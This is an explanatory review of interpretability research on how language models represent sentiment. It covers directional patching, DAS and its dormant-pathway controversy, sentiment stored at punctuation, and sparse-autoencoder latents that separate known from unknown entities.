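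Their result on curvature is the most relevant to the idea of a straight sentiment axis. When all the emotions must be arranged along a single line, a method that follows the bend of the V preserves more of the neighbourhoods than a straight projection does. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gain was 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral. With two or more dimensions, the advantage nearly disappears. Choi and Weber conclude that the space is only modestly curved and that linear methods remain a good approximation. The path from anger to joy bends through neutral, and a straight line between them crosses a region with few real texts. Swapping the values of a positive and a negative review along one direction moves them along such a line.

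## Changing a model's output along the sentiment direction

Swapping sentiment values between a positive and a negative review tests whether the model uses the sentiment direction. For example, one template review might contain "incredible" and "enjoyed", and the other "horrible" and "hated". In some layer, the value along the direction d might be 2 at "incredible" and −1.8 at "horrible" (invented numbers). The experimenter adds −3.8d to the vector at "incredible", which changes its value to −1.8, gives "enjoyed" the value from "hated" in the same way, and lets the remaining layers run. The rest of each vector is unchanged, including whatever identifies the word. If the model now gives "terrible" a higher probability than "great", changing those two values was enough to reverse the sentiment of its output.

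Tigges and colleagues scored such patches in two ways. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the logit difference changes sign. The shift measures how far the logit difference moves, on a scale where 0% is no change and 100% is a full reversal, for example from +3 to −3. A shift of 50% brings the logit difference to zero, so the output favours neither answer.

The researchers tested the directions in Pythia-1.4b on template reviews with new adjectives and on real sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Only the 2023 version of the paper includes the table rows for the mean difference and principal components.

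| Method | Template: flips | Template: shift | Treebank: flips | Treebank: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 109.8% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 71.1% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 73.9% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 67.2% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Principal components | 72.7% | 62.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

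On the templates, every fitted direction reverses most of the verdicts. The flip rates are all multiples of 1/22, so the test probably had about 22 prompts, and regression may have beaten k-means by only three of them. Each figure comes from the layer that worked best for that method, so all of them are slightly inflated.

The treebank is a much harder test. Tigges and colleagues took phrases from its test portion, reduced the labels to positive and negative, and put each phrase into the frame "Review Text: … Review Sentiment:". They kept only the phrases that Pythia-1.4b classified correctly, which removed 17%, and matched positive with negative phrases of the same number of tokens to get 460 pairs. Equal length makes it more likely that emotional words are at similar positions but doesn't guarantee it, so a patch may give a strongly negative value to a word like "the" and a neutral one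 to "wonderful". It is impressive that a direction learned from a few dozen adjectives in one sentence reverses 53.5% of these classifications from a single layer.

The maximum possible effect is also unclear because the table has no row for swapping the whole activation, so some of the failures may come from the pairing or from changing only one layer. Tigges and colleagues did make this comparison for GPT2-small on the template reviews, patching the adjective and verb positions for a group of attention heads that account for most of the model's performance on this task. Patching along the sentiment direction alone flipped 58.3% of the predictions and lowered the logit difference by 54.8%. Patching in all directions flipped 97% and lowered it by 75%. The sentiment direction accounts for about three quarters of the change in logit difference, but many predictions flip only when the rest of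 the activation changes too.

Some of what is missing may be sentiment that lies outside any single direction. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the sentiment study with showing that the direction is causal, but suggests that one direction may not fully capture sentiment. It compares positive and negative texts about the same event to see whether the way a text uses sentiment changes the representation in ways that a shared direction doesn't account for.

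### Why DAS does so much better

On the treebank, DAS flips about three times as many predictions as regression or the mean difference. The average shifts differ much less: 47.0% for DAS, 30.8% for regression and 27.5% for the mean difference. A prediction flips only when its shift passes 50%, and the DAS average is close to that threshold, so a moderately larger shift produces many more flips. DAS still shifts predictions more than the other methods, and some simple algebra suggests why.

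Let Δ be the difference between the activations of the two reviews at a token, and let g be the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation moves the logit difference fastest. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, swapping the value along a unit vector d changes the logit difference by about

(Δ · d)(d · g).

The first factor is how much the reviews differ along d, and the second is how strongly the output responds to d. The mean difference points along the average Δ and is computed without g. DAS trains on the product, which is largest when d lies halfway between Δ and g. If Δ and g pointed the same way, DAS would have no advantage over the mean difference.

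If this explanation is right, the template shifts of 73.9% and 109.8% imply that Δ and g are about 60 degrees apart and that the DAS direction is 30 degrees from the mean difference. In the first layer of Pythia-2.8b, the angle between the DAS direction and the mean difference is 31 degrees. That is a different model and probably a different layer, so the close match may be luck, but the explanation at least gives a plausible angle.

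On this explanation, DAS does better because it favours directions that affect the output, even if the training reviews barely differ along them. This could be harmless, since real reviews may vary along those directions more than the templates do, in which case DAS has found a better sentiment direction than the probes. It could also mean that DAS found a way to change the output that the model doesn't normally use. The flip rates are consistent with both possibilities.

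### Removing sentiment and adding it

Most IMDB reviews are several sentences long, so they test whether the direction still matters in longer text. Tigges and colleagues added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and selected 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative ones that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. They then ablated the DAS directions at every token in every layer, which stops later layers from restoring the information. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%.

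Accuracy started at 100% because of how the reviews were selected. Chance is 50%, so the ablation removed 43 of the 50 percentage points above chance, or 86%. The drop would be smaller across all reviews, because accuracy would start lower.

Selection also makes any disturbance look worse than it is. A model that knows the answer for 60 of 100 reviews and guesses on the other 40 would get 80 right, 20 of them by luck. If an intervention only reshuffled the guesses, accuracy on all 100 reviews would stay at 80%, but accuracy on the 80 selected for being right would drop from 100% to 87.5%. The fall to 57% is far too large for selection alone to explain. But a model that always answers "positive" would also score 50% here, so we can't tell from this result whether the intervention removed information about sentiment or did damage that biased the model's answers. The IMDB test has no control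 with random directions, although ablating random directions in a similar test on the treebank changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The same selection mostly helps the patching experiment, because a flip has a clear meaning only if the model originally classified both phrases in a pair correctly. However, the results don't cover phrases the model misclassified, which probably include many of the ambiguous and sarcastic ones.

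Tigges and colleagues also gave GPT2-small an enthusiastic film review that breaks off after "I thought the movie was just very". They added negative multiples of the sentiment direction to the first layer while the model continued the review, and GPT-4 labelled the continuations. The continuations became steadily more negative as the multiple went from 0 to −20, without becoming completely incoherent.

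This steering test is the weakest of the causal tests. It uses one prompt and steers the output only from positive to negative, with no random direction for comparison. The steering strengths are also extreme. In ordinary web text, values along the k-means direction in the same layer stay within a few units of zero, so if the steering used a direction of length 1, −20 is several times further from zero than anything the later layers normally receive. Tigges and colleagues share this concern, and rely on the smoothness of the change together with the patching results.

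### Why the middle layers matter

The direction might only record which words are positive and which are negative. A model needs some information of this kind in its word embeddings, the starting vectors it looks up for each token, and patching might only replace one word's associations with another's. If so, patching should work best in the first layer, where the vector at each word is still mostly its embedding.

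Tigges and colleagues repeated the treebank test at each layer, this time ending each prompt with "Overall the movie was very" and comparing "good" with "bad". Directions fitted on the templates generally transferred best near the middle of the network. This pattern appeared in GPT2-small and three Pythia models, and the 2024 version adds Gemma-2B and Qwen-1.8B. By the middle layers, attention has added context to each word's representation, so a direction there can represent what the word contributes to the sentence as well as its usual associations. This agrees with the negation experiment, where the value at "doubt" changed sign after a few layers.

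The argument is good but not decisive. Each layer has its own fitted direction, so a poor result in the first layer could mean that the fit there captured peculiarities of the 55 training adjectives. Poor results in late layers could simply mean that attention heads have already copied the sentiment to where the model uses it, so patching there has little effect. Tigges and colleagues call their interpretation, that models form abstract concepts in the middle layers, a speculative hypothesis. The more modest conclusion, that the effect doesn't come from word embeddings alone, seems safe.

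### A patch that creates its own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that directional patching can succeed through a pathway that is inactive in normal use. Their work, also a MATS project supervised by Nanda, is directly relevant to DAS.

Their smallest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. Only the third unit carries x to the output, because the first has no connection to it and the second is always 0. They call the second unit dormant because it is connected to the output but never changes.

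Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third unit unchanged, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 produces. But the patch achieves this by using the first unit's information about the input to switch on the second unit, which no normal input does. In the formula above, the first unit contributes only to Δ and the second only to g. Makelov and colleagues prove that the most effective mixture of two such directions uses them in equal parts. A method that trains on the effect of patching will tend to find this mixture.

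They then found the same thing in GPT2-small. The prompt describes two people, such as Mary and John, visiting a shop. It ends just as John is handing something over, and the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had already found that some attention heads write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS inside that MLP and in the residual stream just after it.

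On their scale, 100% means that the patch made the two names equally likely, which would be 50% in the sentiment table. The share of predictions that flipped is in brackets.

| What the patch replaces | Inside the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value along the DAS direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Value along the part that later components read | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
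| The whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

Inside the MLP, patching one direction seems to produce about half the intended effect, but patching the entire activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The one-direction patch also loses most of its effect when the part of the direction that cannot influence the output is removed. In the residual stream, by contrast, all three patches have large effects.

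The difference comes from the architecture. An MLP in GPT2-small has 3,072 hidden entries but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions have no influence on anything later. The real signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect can't depend on anything the MLP had learned. The residual stream is a bottleneck because everything already computed at a token has to pass through it to reach the later layers. They therefore consider patches there less prone to the illusion, and recommend using DAS at such bottlenecks and checking its results by other means.

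### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger co-invented DAS and co-wrote the sentiment paper, which therefore has authors on both sides of the dispute.

Their main objection is to the word "illusion". Activations from real inputs vary in some directions that later layers use and some that they ignore, and a faithful description of a feature may include both. Removing the ignored part can therefore weaken a patch even when the direction describes the feature faithfully. They show this on the three-unit network with the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine. The part of it that later layers use is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by that standard this direction would be an illusion too.

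The calculation depends on not rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1. Patching along a direction uses a unit vector, and Wu and colleagues mention that the original code does rescale it. They say that rescaling makes the problem worse, but it makes the output exactly 5, so the honest direction passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because the network's single output depends on only one direction, and the part of either vector that affects the output points along it. The toy network therefore can't support or refute the test. The MLP results don't have this problem, since 768 dimensions of the MLP's activations can affect the output.

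Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. They see a direction that flips at most 4.2% of predictions, in a model that gets 91.6% right, as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit-based score can be large even when no prediction changes. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to a task like this one, so a single component that closes half the gap matters even if it rarely flips a prediction alone. That seems right about components in general, but replacing this MLP's whole activation doesn't help at all, so the argument is not a reason to think this MLP contributes to the task.

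Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Training on one pair can produce a direction that just returns the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues want DAS trained on many examples and tested on different ones.

The sentiment study meets that standard because its direction generalised to new adjectives and then to real reviews. But the experiment on names met it too, since the MLP direction still worked on a test set with different names, objects, places and sentence templates. Generalisation rules out a direction that only fits its training examples, but it doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, which can also generalise.

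The two groups differ more in terminology than in practice. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and found a flip rate of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Whichever terminology is used, the residual stream is the place to look for this signal.

### How far the simpler methods protect the result

Tigges and colleagues patched the sentiment direction in the residual stream, where this problem is less likely. In GPT2-small, patching all directions had a larger effect than patching the sentiment direction alone, the opposite of the pattern inside the MLP. They did not split their direction into a part that later components read and a part they ignore, so they have not ruled out the problem directly. They do include logistic regression as a sanity check on DAS.

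The mean difference is a better check than the paper claims. A dormant direction is one along which positive and negative reviews have the same value. The difference between the two groups' averages is exactly zero along any such direction, so the mean difference cannot have a dormant component, at least for the reviews used to fit it. The same holds for k-means when its clusters match the labels. Regression is a slightly weaker check because it can put weight on directions where the averages agree if that reduces noise, but in most of the models its direction was nearly identical to the mean difference.

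On the treebank, the mean difference flips 17.4% of predictions and achieves a shift of 27.5%, which is 59% of the shift DAS achieves. That much of the effect is hard to attribute to a dormant pathway. The rest of DAS's advantage, including most of its 53.5% flip rate, may well be genuine, but a dormant pathway could also explain it. 17% is therefore the safer number to quote for how often a direction found without looking at the output can flip a prediction on real text.

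The extra dimensions that made DAS overfit also lowered its flip rate on the treebank, to 49.0% with two dimensions and 39.4% with three, while the shift on the templates stayed at about 110%.

None of the simpler methods can rule out a confound. If the positive adjectives in the list differ from the negative ones in some other way that affects the output, the mean difference will include that difference too. The transfer to real reviews makes this less of a worry.

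### Controls of matched size

The random directions in the sentiment study are a fairly weak baseline. Two reviews hardly differ along a random direction, so swapping their values barely changes the activations, and little change in the output is expected. This matters more for ablation, where any sufficiently large damage lowers accuracy, than for patching, where a mere disturbance is unlikely to turn positive verdicts negative and negative ones positive.

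*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control in two chat models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers computed directions for eight emotions from 7,417 Reddit comments. Each direction was the average activation for that emotion minus the average of the other seven. The eight directions sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. The researchers removed this seven-dimensional subspace from the text tokens in one layer and asked the model whether the text was positive or negative.

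On 600 tweets, completely removing the emotion subspace reduced accuracy by 9.33 percentage points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger. Removing a random seven-dimensional subspace reduced it by 0.78 and 0.46 points. These drops are not directly comparable, because removing the emotion subspace also changed the activations much more, by 4.66% and 8.10% of their squared length, against 0.77% and 0.35% for random removal.

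Khan and colleagues then scaled down the emotion removal, separately for each text, until it changed the activations by as much as the random removal did. They repeated this with 50 random subspaces. The table shows how much more accuracy fell after removing emotion than after the random removal, with p-values adjusted for the eight comparisons.

| Model | Texts | Extra loss (points) | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
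|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tweets | 2.39 | 1.21 to 3.67 | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Tweets | 1.10 | 0.22 to 2.05 | 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SST-2 | 0.66 | −0.10 to 1.49 | 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SST-2 | 0.57 | 0.12 to 1.09 | 0.110 |

The effect on tweets is clear in the smaller model and borderline in the larger, where an interval adjusted for all eight comparisons includes zero. On SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the effect is not significant in either model after the adjustment. But with 600 sentences, a loss of 0.57 percentage points is between three and four sentences, so the test could easily miss a small effect.

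Matching the size of the change makes these numbers hard to compare with the IMDB result. The size of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed. To match the random subspaces, the experimenters could remove only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and about 20% in the larger. Later layers could still read the rest. The matched test therefore measures how sensitive the model is to a small change in the emotion subspace, and gives little evidence of how much the model depends on the information there.

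The experiment by Khan and colleagues also tests a different claim from the sentiment study. They removed a seven-dimensional space, built from emotion labels, in a single layer of a chat model. Tigges and colleagues changed one direction fitted to positive and negative words, and in the IMDB test they changed it in every layer. The seven-dimensional space contained only 41% to 59% of the squared length of a sentiment direction that Khan and colleagues computed from labelled examples, so even removing the whole space would have left much of that direction intact. A null result on SST-2 from this experiment is therefore no evidence that the sentiment direction is inactive.

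In another experiment, they steered both models along the sentiment direction and along 50 random directions, always by the same fraction of the activation's length. At a strength of 5%, the sentiment direction changed the gap between "positive" and "negative" by two to five times as much as the most effective random direction, on both tweets and SST-2. The size of the push therefore can't explain the difference. This supports the claim that a single direction has an unusually strong influence on sentiment judgements. Like all steering experiments, though, it doesn't show how much the models rely on that direction without steering.

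## Sentiment stored at commas, full stops and names

The interventions so far changed sentiment at emotional words or at every token at once, so they don't show how sentiment gets from a word like "loves" to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Tigges and colleagues found that attention heads at the last token read some of it directly from the emotional words. Their models also gather sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas, full stops and repeated names, and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif. They compare it to the special token that BERT's designers added for classifying whole texts, although their models do this without a token designed for it.

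### Two routes through a party story

The test uses the party story about Carl, who hates parties, and Jack, who loves them. It ends with "Jack feels very", and the score is the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous". The model has to use Jack's attitude in particular, because the emotional words about Carl and Jack cancel out when added up. The comma after "Jack loves parties" is one place where that attitude could be stored.

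To test this in Pythia-2.8b, the researchers ran the story and a version with the preferences swapped, then patched value vectors from one run into the other. They froze the attention patterns so that every head kept reading from the same tokens with the same weights. Otherwise, a patch at the commas might have caused later heads to read from different tokens, and the result would have been weak evidence of what the commas contain. When they patched the phrases before the commas, they also held the values at the punctuation fixed, because the new sentiment could otherwise have reached the end of the prompt through the commas.

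Patching only the phrases changed the logit difference by −38%. Patching only the commas and full stops changed it by −37%, and patching all the values by −75%. The punctuation therefore had about as much influence as the words that express the preference. (In the 2023 version, Tigges and colleagues describe the −37% as the effect of the two commas alone. The 2024 version includes the two full stops, so the commas' own share is uncertain.)

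These figures are probably ordinary percentage changes, so −100% means no preference between the answers and −200% means a full reversal. The paper's glossary defines 100% as a full reversal, but by that definition some of the other models would overshoot the opposite answer by more than half. If the figures are ordinary percentage changes, Pythia-2.8b still slightly favours its original answer after the largest patch. The remaining preference presumably depends on differences in where the heads attend, which are excluded because the attention patterns are frozen. Punctuation therefore accounts for half of the effect that passes through the values, which is less than half of the whole effect.

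### Other models

The researchers repeated the experiment in six more models. The last column divides the effect of patching punctuation by the effect of patching everything.

| Model | Phrases only | Punctuation only | All | Punctuation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −38% | −37% | −75% | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −46% | −68% | −152% | 45% |
| Mistral-7b | −16% | −100% | −155% | 65% |
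| Gemma-2b | −68% | −42% | −152% | 28% |
| Gemma-7b | −42% | −52% | −120% | 43% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −71% | −72% | −181% | 40% |
| Qwen-7b | −32% | −36% | −145% | 25% |

Punctuation matters in all seven models. Its effect is clearly smaller than that of the phrases only in Gemma-2b, and in Mistral-7b it is six times as large. These results are good evidence that the motif is not limited to one model family.

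The even split in Pythia-2.8b is less general. It is the only model in which the effects of the phrases and the punctuation add up to the total. In five of the others, the sum falls short of the total by between a fifth and just over a quarter, and in Qwen-7b by more than half. Some of the shortfall may come from words in neither group, such as "joins" and "avoids", which also express the preference. The model may also respond more than proportionally when the phrases and the punctuation change together. Under either explanation, it is fair to say that half of the sentiment goes through punctuation in Pythia-2.8b, but not in Qwen-7b.

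### Distance from the emotional words

If punctuation stores sentiment, it should matter more when the emotional words are further away. To test this, the researchers ended each preference with a full stop ("John loves parties.") and then added irrelevant text, for example about a red hat and a bicycle. They divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

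The ratio was 0.29 with no filler, 0.63 with 10 tokens of filler, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The full stops' share of the two effects combined rose from 22% to 53%.

The trend is steady, but it comes from four lengths of filler in one story template. The ratio would also rise if the phrases lost influence while the full stops kept theirs, and the researchers don't report the two effects separately. The filler sentences begin with "He", so the model may also store John's attitude at that pronoun, where neither patch would change it. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the motif may become more important as models handle longer texts. That is plausible, but 22 tokens is about one sentence, so this experiment doesn't test long texts.

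The share of sentiment carried by punctuation seems to depend a good deal on how a sentence is built. This may explain why the ratio of 0.29 differs from the result of the first experiment, where punctuation and phrases were about equal without any filler. In that experiment's story, the words "and joins them whenever possible" already separate the comma from what follows, and the patch covers four punctuation marks.

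### Heads that write and heads that read

Tigges and colleagues first noticed the motif while tracing which attention heads affect GPT2-small's output on the film-review template, where the word "movie" appears a second time just before the end. They used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another. They began with the heads that affect the output most directly and worked backwards.

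They found nine heads. In the usual notation, 7.1 is head 1 in layer 7.

| Role | Heads | Where they read |
|---|---|---|
| Write sentiment to the second "movie" | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | The adjective and verb |
| Read the summary | 8.5, 9.10 | Mainly the second "movie" |
| Read both | 9.2 | The second "movie" and the adjective |
| Read the emotional words directly | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | The adjective and verb |

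The order of the layers fits this account, since all the writing heads come before the reading heads. When the researchers patched what 7.1 and 7.5 pass on through 8.5 and 9.2, the logit difference shifted by 7% and 4%. Patching the same heads' output at other tokens had no comparable effect, so they seem to store the sentiment specifically at "movie". But these shifts are small, and three heads in the circuit read the adjective and verb directly. In a prompt this short, the summary seems to add to what those heads read rather than carry all the sentiment information.

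The earlier patches at the adjective and verb acted through this circuit. Changing only the sentiment direction there flipped 58.3% of outputs, which suggests that the circuit relies largely on that direction. But the patches changed the source of both routes at once, so we can't use them to measure how much sentiment passes through "movie".

Summaries play a larger part in Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model that could do the party stories. Its heads at the last token read mostly from the repeated name and from "feels", and heads at those two tokens read mainly from the comma after the relevant preference. Information about Jack's attitude thus moves from the phrase to the comma, then to the second "Jack" and "feels", and then to the prediction. Several heads perform two of these steps, which is possible because a head operates at every token position. The same head can copy from the comma to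 the name and also read, at the last token, what earlier heads have copied.

Tigges and colleagues did not work out in detail how sentiment gets to the comma. In the 2023 version they wrote that the comma-reading heads relied "partially" on the comma, and in the 2024 version "primarily". However, they found that some heads react mostly to patches at the commas and others mostly to patches at the phrases. This suggests that reading a summary is not just a side effect of attending to anything emotional, since one would then expect the same heads to react to both.

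### Commas in real reviews

Both templates put punctuation and nouns in convenient places. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a better test because its writers put commas wherever the sentence needed them. As with IMDB, the researchers kept only reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, but here they also required each review to contain a comma. They then mean-ablated either the DAS direction or the whole activation in every layer.

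| What the ablation replaces | Accuracy | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | none |
| Random directions, all tokens | over 99% | under 1% |
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 62% | −71% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | −18% |
| Whole activation, commas only | 81% | −17% |

The abstracts of the two versions report the same results in different units. The 2023 abstract reports that the model loses 76% of its above-chance accuracy when the ablation covers all tokens, and 36% when it covers only commas. The 2024 abstract reports accuracy falling from 100% to 62% and 82% respectively. Chance is 50%, so a drop of 38 points is 76% of the 50 points above chance, and a drop of 18 points is 36%.

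By either measure, ablating the commas does nearly half as much damage as ablating every token (18 points out of 38), even though each review has only a few commas. A model may store the same sentiment in several places, in which case removing one copy would do less damage than its contribution suggests. The other tokens therefore don't necessarily hold the remaining half.

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows. Replacing a comma's whole activation with that of an average comma deletes everything specific to the review, including its topic, its grammar and any sentiment stored in other directions. If commas held much useful sentiment outside the one DAS direction, this should do clearly more harm than deleting that direction alone. Replacing the whole activation lowers accuracy by 19 points, compared with 18 for deleting the direction, and reduces the logit difference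 slightly less. For this task, the DAS direction seems to carry nearly everything that the commas contribute.

Patching the sentiment direction at the commas has the same effect as patching the whole activation there, which also eases the worry about dormant pathways. In the MLP that Makelov and colleagues studied, the warning sign was that patching a single direction had a large effect while patching the whole activation had none.

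The totals could be equal even if different reviews went wrong in each case, and the result covers only a choice between "positive" and "negative". By contrast, at the emotional words in GPT2-small, patching all directions flipped far more outputs than patching one. Perhaps a word like "horrible" carries several kinds of information that affect the answer, and the model copies only the overall sentiment to the comma. This is a guess, because the models and interventions differ.

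The experiment lacks a control for the commas. The comparison with random directions shows that the effect is specific to the sentiment direction, but not that it is specific to commas. A control would ablate the sentiment direction at an equal number of other unemotional tokens, such as "the" or "of". If accuracy fell by 18 points there too, the motif would be real but would have little to do with punctuation.

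### Later evidence on punctuation

Other researchers have since found information about properties other than sentiment at punctuation. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for where LLaMA-2 models represent whether a statement is true. They took a prompt containing the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and one layer at a time. Apart from the city name and the end of the prompt, the patches that moved the answer towards "TRUE" were at the statement's last word and its full stop. The 7B and 13B models behaved this way on every type of statement tested. The 70B model did so for cities but not for Spanish translations, so a larger model doesn't necessarily rely on this pattern more.

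Marks and Tegmark also had a practical reason to use the full stop, which has little meaning of its own. When they plotted activations at the last word instead, the word itself sometimes dominated. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

It is harder to tell whether punctuation is special. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model to rebuild the preceding text from the activations at a single token. In the OPT, Phi and Llama families, this worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", while nouns gave some of the worst results. The missing control therefore matters more, since "the" may hold as much as a comma. But like a probe, the method shows what can be recovered from an activation, which may differ from what the model uses.

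Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from the input of four models. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on a test with facts scattered through long texts. The larger loss on long texts fits the distance effect in the party stories. However, text without punctuation is also harder to parse, so these losses don't clearly show that the models store information at punctuation.

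Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SepLLM*, came closer to the missing control while trying to save memory. A model generating text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct's cache, they kept only the first few tokens, the 256 most recent ones, and all separators (punctuation and line breaks). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 77.2% with 47% of the cache, against 77.8% with all of it. When they dropped the separators and used the space for additional recent tokens, it scored 70.9%. Keeping tokens at fixed intervals also worked significantly worse than keeping separators.

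So keeping separators helps more than keeping an equal number of arbitrary tokens, at least for this task. But each prompt contained eight worked examples before the problem, and the problem probably fits within the 256 most recent tokens, so the separators may only have had to preserve the gist of the examples. *SemantiCache* (2026) also keeps the cache entries of delimiters and merges similar tokens between them, though this design choice doesn't test what delimiters store.

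The most direct test so far had mixed results. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma models on short logic puzzles, such as whether Harry is round if he is tall and tall people are round. In one layer at a time, they set the activations to zero either at full stops and question marks or at all other tokens. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

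The GPT-2 result is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzles end with a question mark and a language model normally produces its answer at the last token. In late layers, the answer should already be at that token, whatever it is. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was indeed enough. The full stops were necessary only in the first five layers, and were not sufficient in any of them.

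Chauhan and colleagues also ran a test that is more relevant to the summarization motif. They replaced the activation at the first full stop with the one from another puzzle, then asked about that other puzzle's first sentence. In DeepSeek, the answers matched the other puzzle about 60% of the time at layer 4, compared with roughly 20% at most other layers. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, where swapping the words of the sentence stopped having much effect. One would expect this if the sentence's content had moved to the full stop by then.

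The swap had almost no effect in Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues suspect this is because Gemma has a longer context window or was trained to imitate a larger model. But patching punctuation had a sizeable effect on both Gemma models in the party stories, so the cause may instead be the logic task or the fine-tuning.

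## Finding detectors for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by each model's own answers, because the names a language model knows depend on the model. They then searched for SAE latents that fire on one group of names and not the other. Tigges and colleagues could start from a word list instead, because people largely agree that a word like "horrible" is negative.

### Sorting names by what a model can recall

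The names and facts come from Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia.

| Type | Names | Facts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year, genre |

Each fact becomes a sentence for the model to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A program compares the completion with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling. A name counts as known if the model gets at least two facts right, and as unknown if it gets them all wrong. Ferrando and colleagues drop the names in between. They use half of the names to find latents, 10% to choose settings and 40% for testing.

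These labels can be wrong in both directions. A model trained on no text about a city may still get its country right from the name, and "drama" is a safe guess for a film's genre. Two lucky guesses are enough for a name to be labelled known. Conversely, a model might have learned a lot about a player's career but get all three tested facts wrong. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge both problems and aim only for a reasonable separation between known and unknown names.

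Random errors mix the two groups and usually make a good latent look worse. Guessable facts are a bigger concern because they can favour the wrong latent. If the known group includes names that contain clues to the answers, a latent that responds to those clues will score well. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses a stricter rule to count how many of 36 models recognise a name. A model gets credit only for a specific, true fact that it could not have guessed or taken from the prompt.

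Knowledge of a name is also a matter of degree. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) built a similar dataset with football players instead of basketball players and a looser test for knowing a fact. Gemma 2 2B passed this test on some facts but not others for 1,865 of their 3,669 names. The two-answer rule would put many of these names in the known group, together with names for which the model gets every fact right.

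### Scoring the latents

Ferrando and colleagues read the residual stream at the last token of each name. For every latent, they count how often its value is above zero. If f(known) is the share of known names on which the latent fires, and f(unknown) the share of unknown names, then its separation scores are

s(known) = f(known) − f(unknown) and s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known).

A latent that fires on 70% of known players and 5% of unknown ones has a known score of 0.65 for players. Every latent gets a separate score for each of the four types of name, and its lowest score determines its rank. The table shows this for two invented latents.

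| Latent | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Ranked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Latent A is chosen over latent B because it works for every type of name, although B is better at detecting known players. The known entity latent is the latent from any layer with the highest worst-case known score, and the unknown entity latent is the equivalent for unknown names. Before choosing, Ferrando and colleagues exclude any latent that fires on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, since it probably responds to something much more common than names.

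For a detector that is either on or off, the AUROC is (1 + s)/2, so a score of 0.65 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.825, and a score of 0.40 to 0.70. The score also doesn't account for how common each group is. If 900 of 1,000 players are unknown to the model, latent A fires on 70 known players and 45 unknown ones, so 39% of the players it fires on are unknown.

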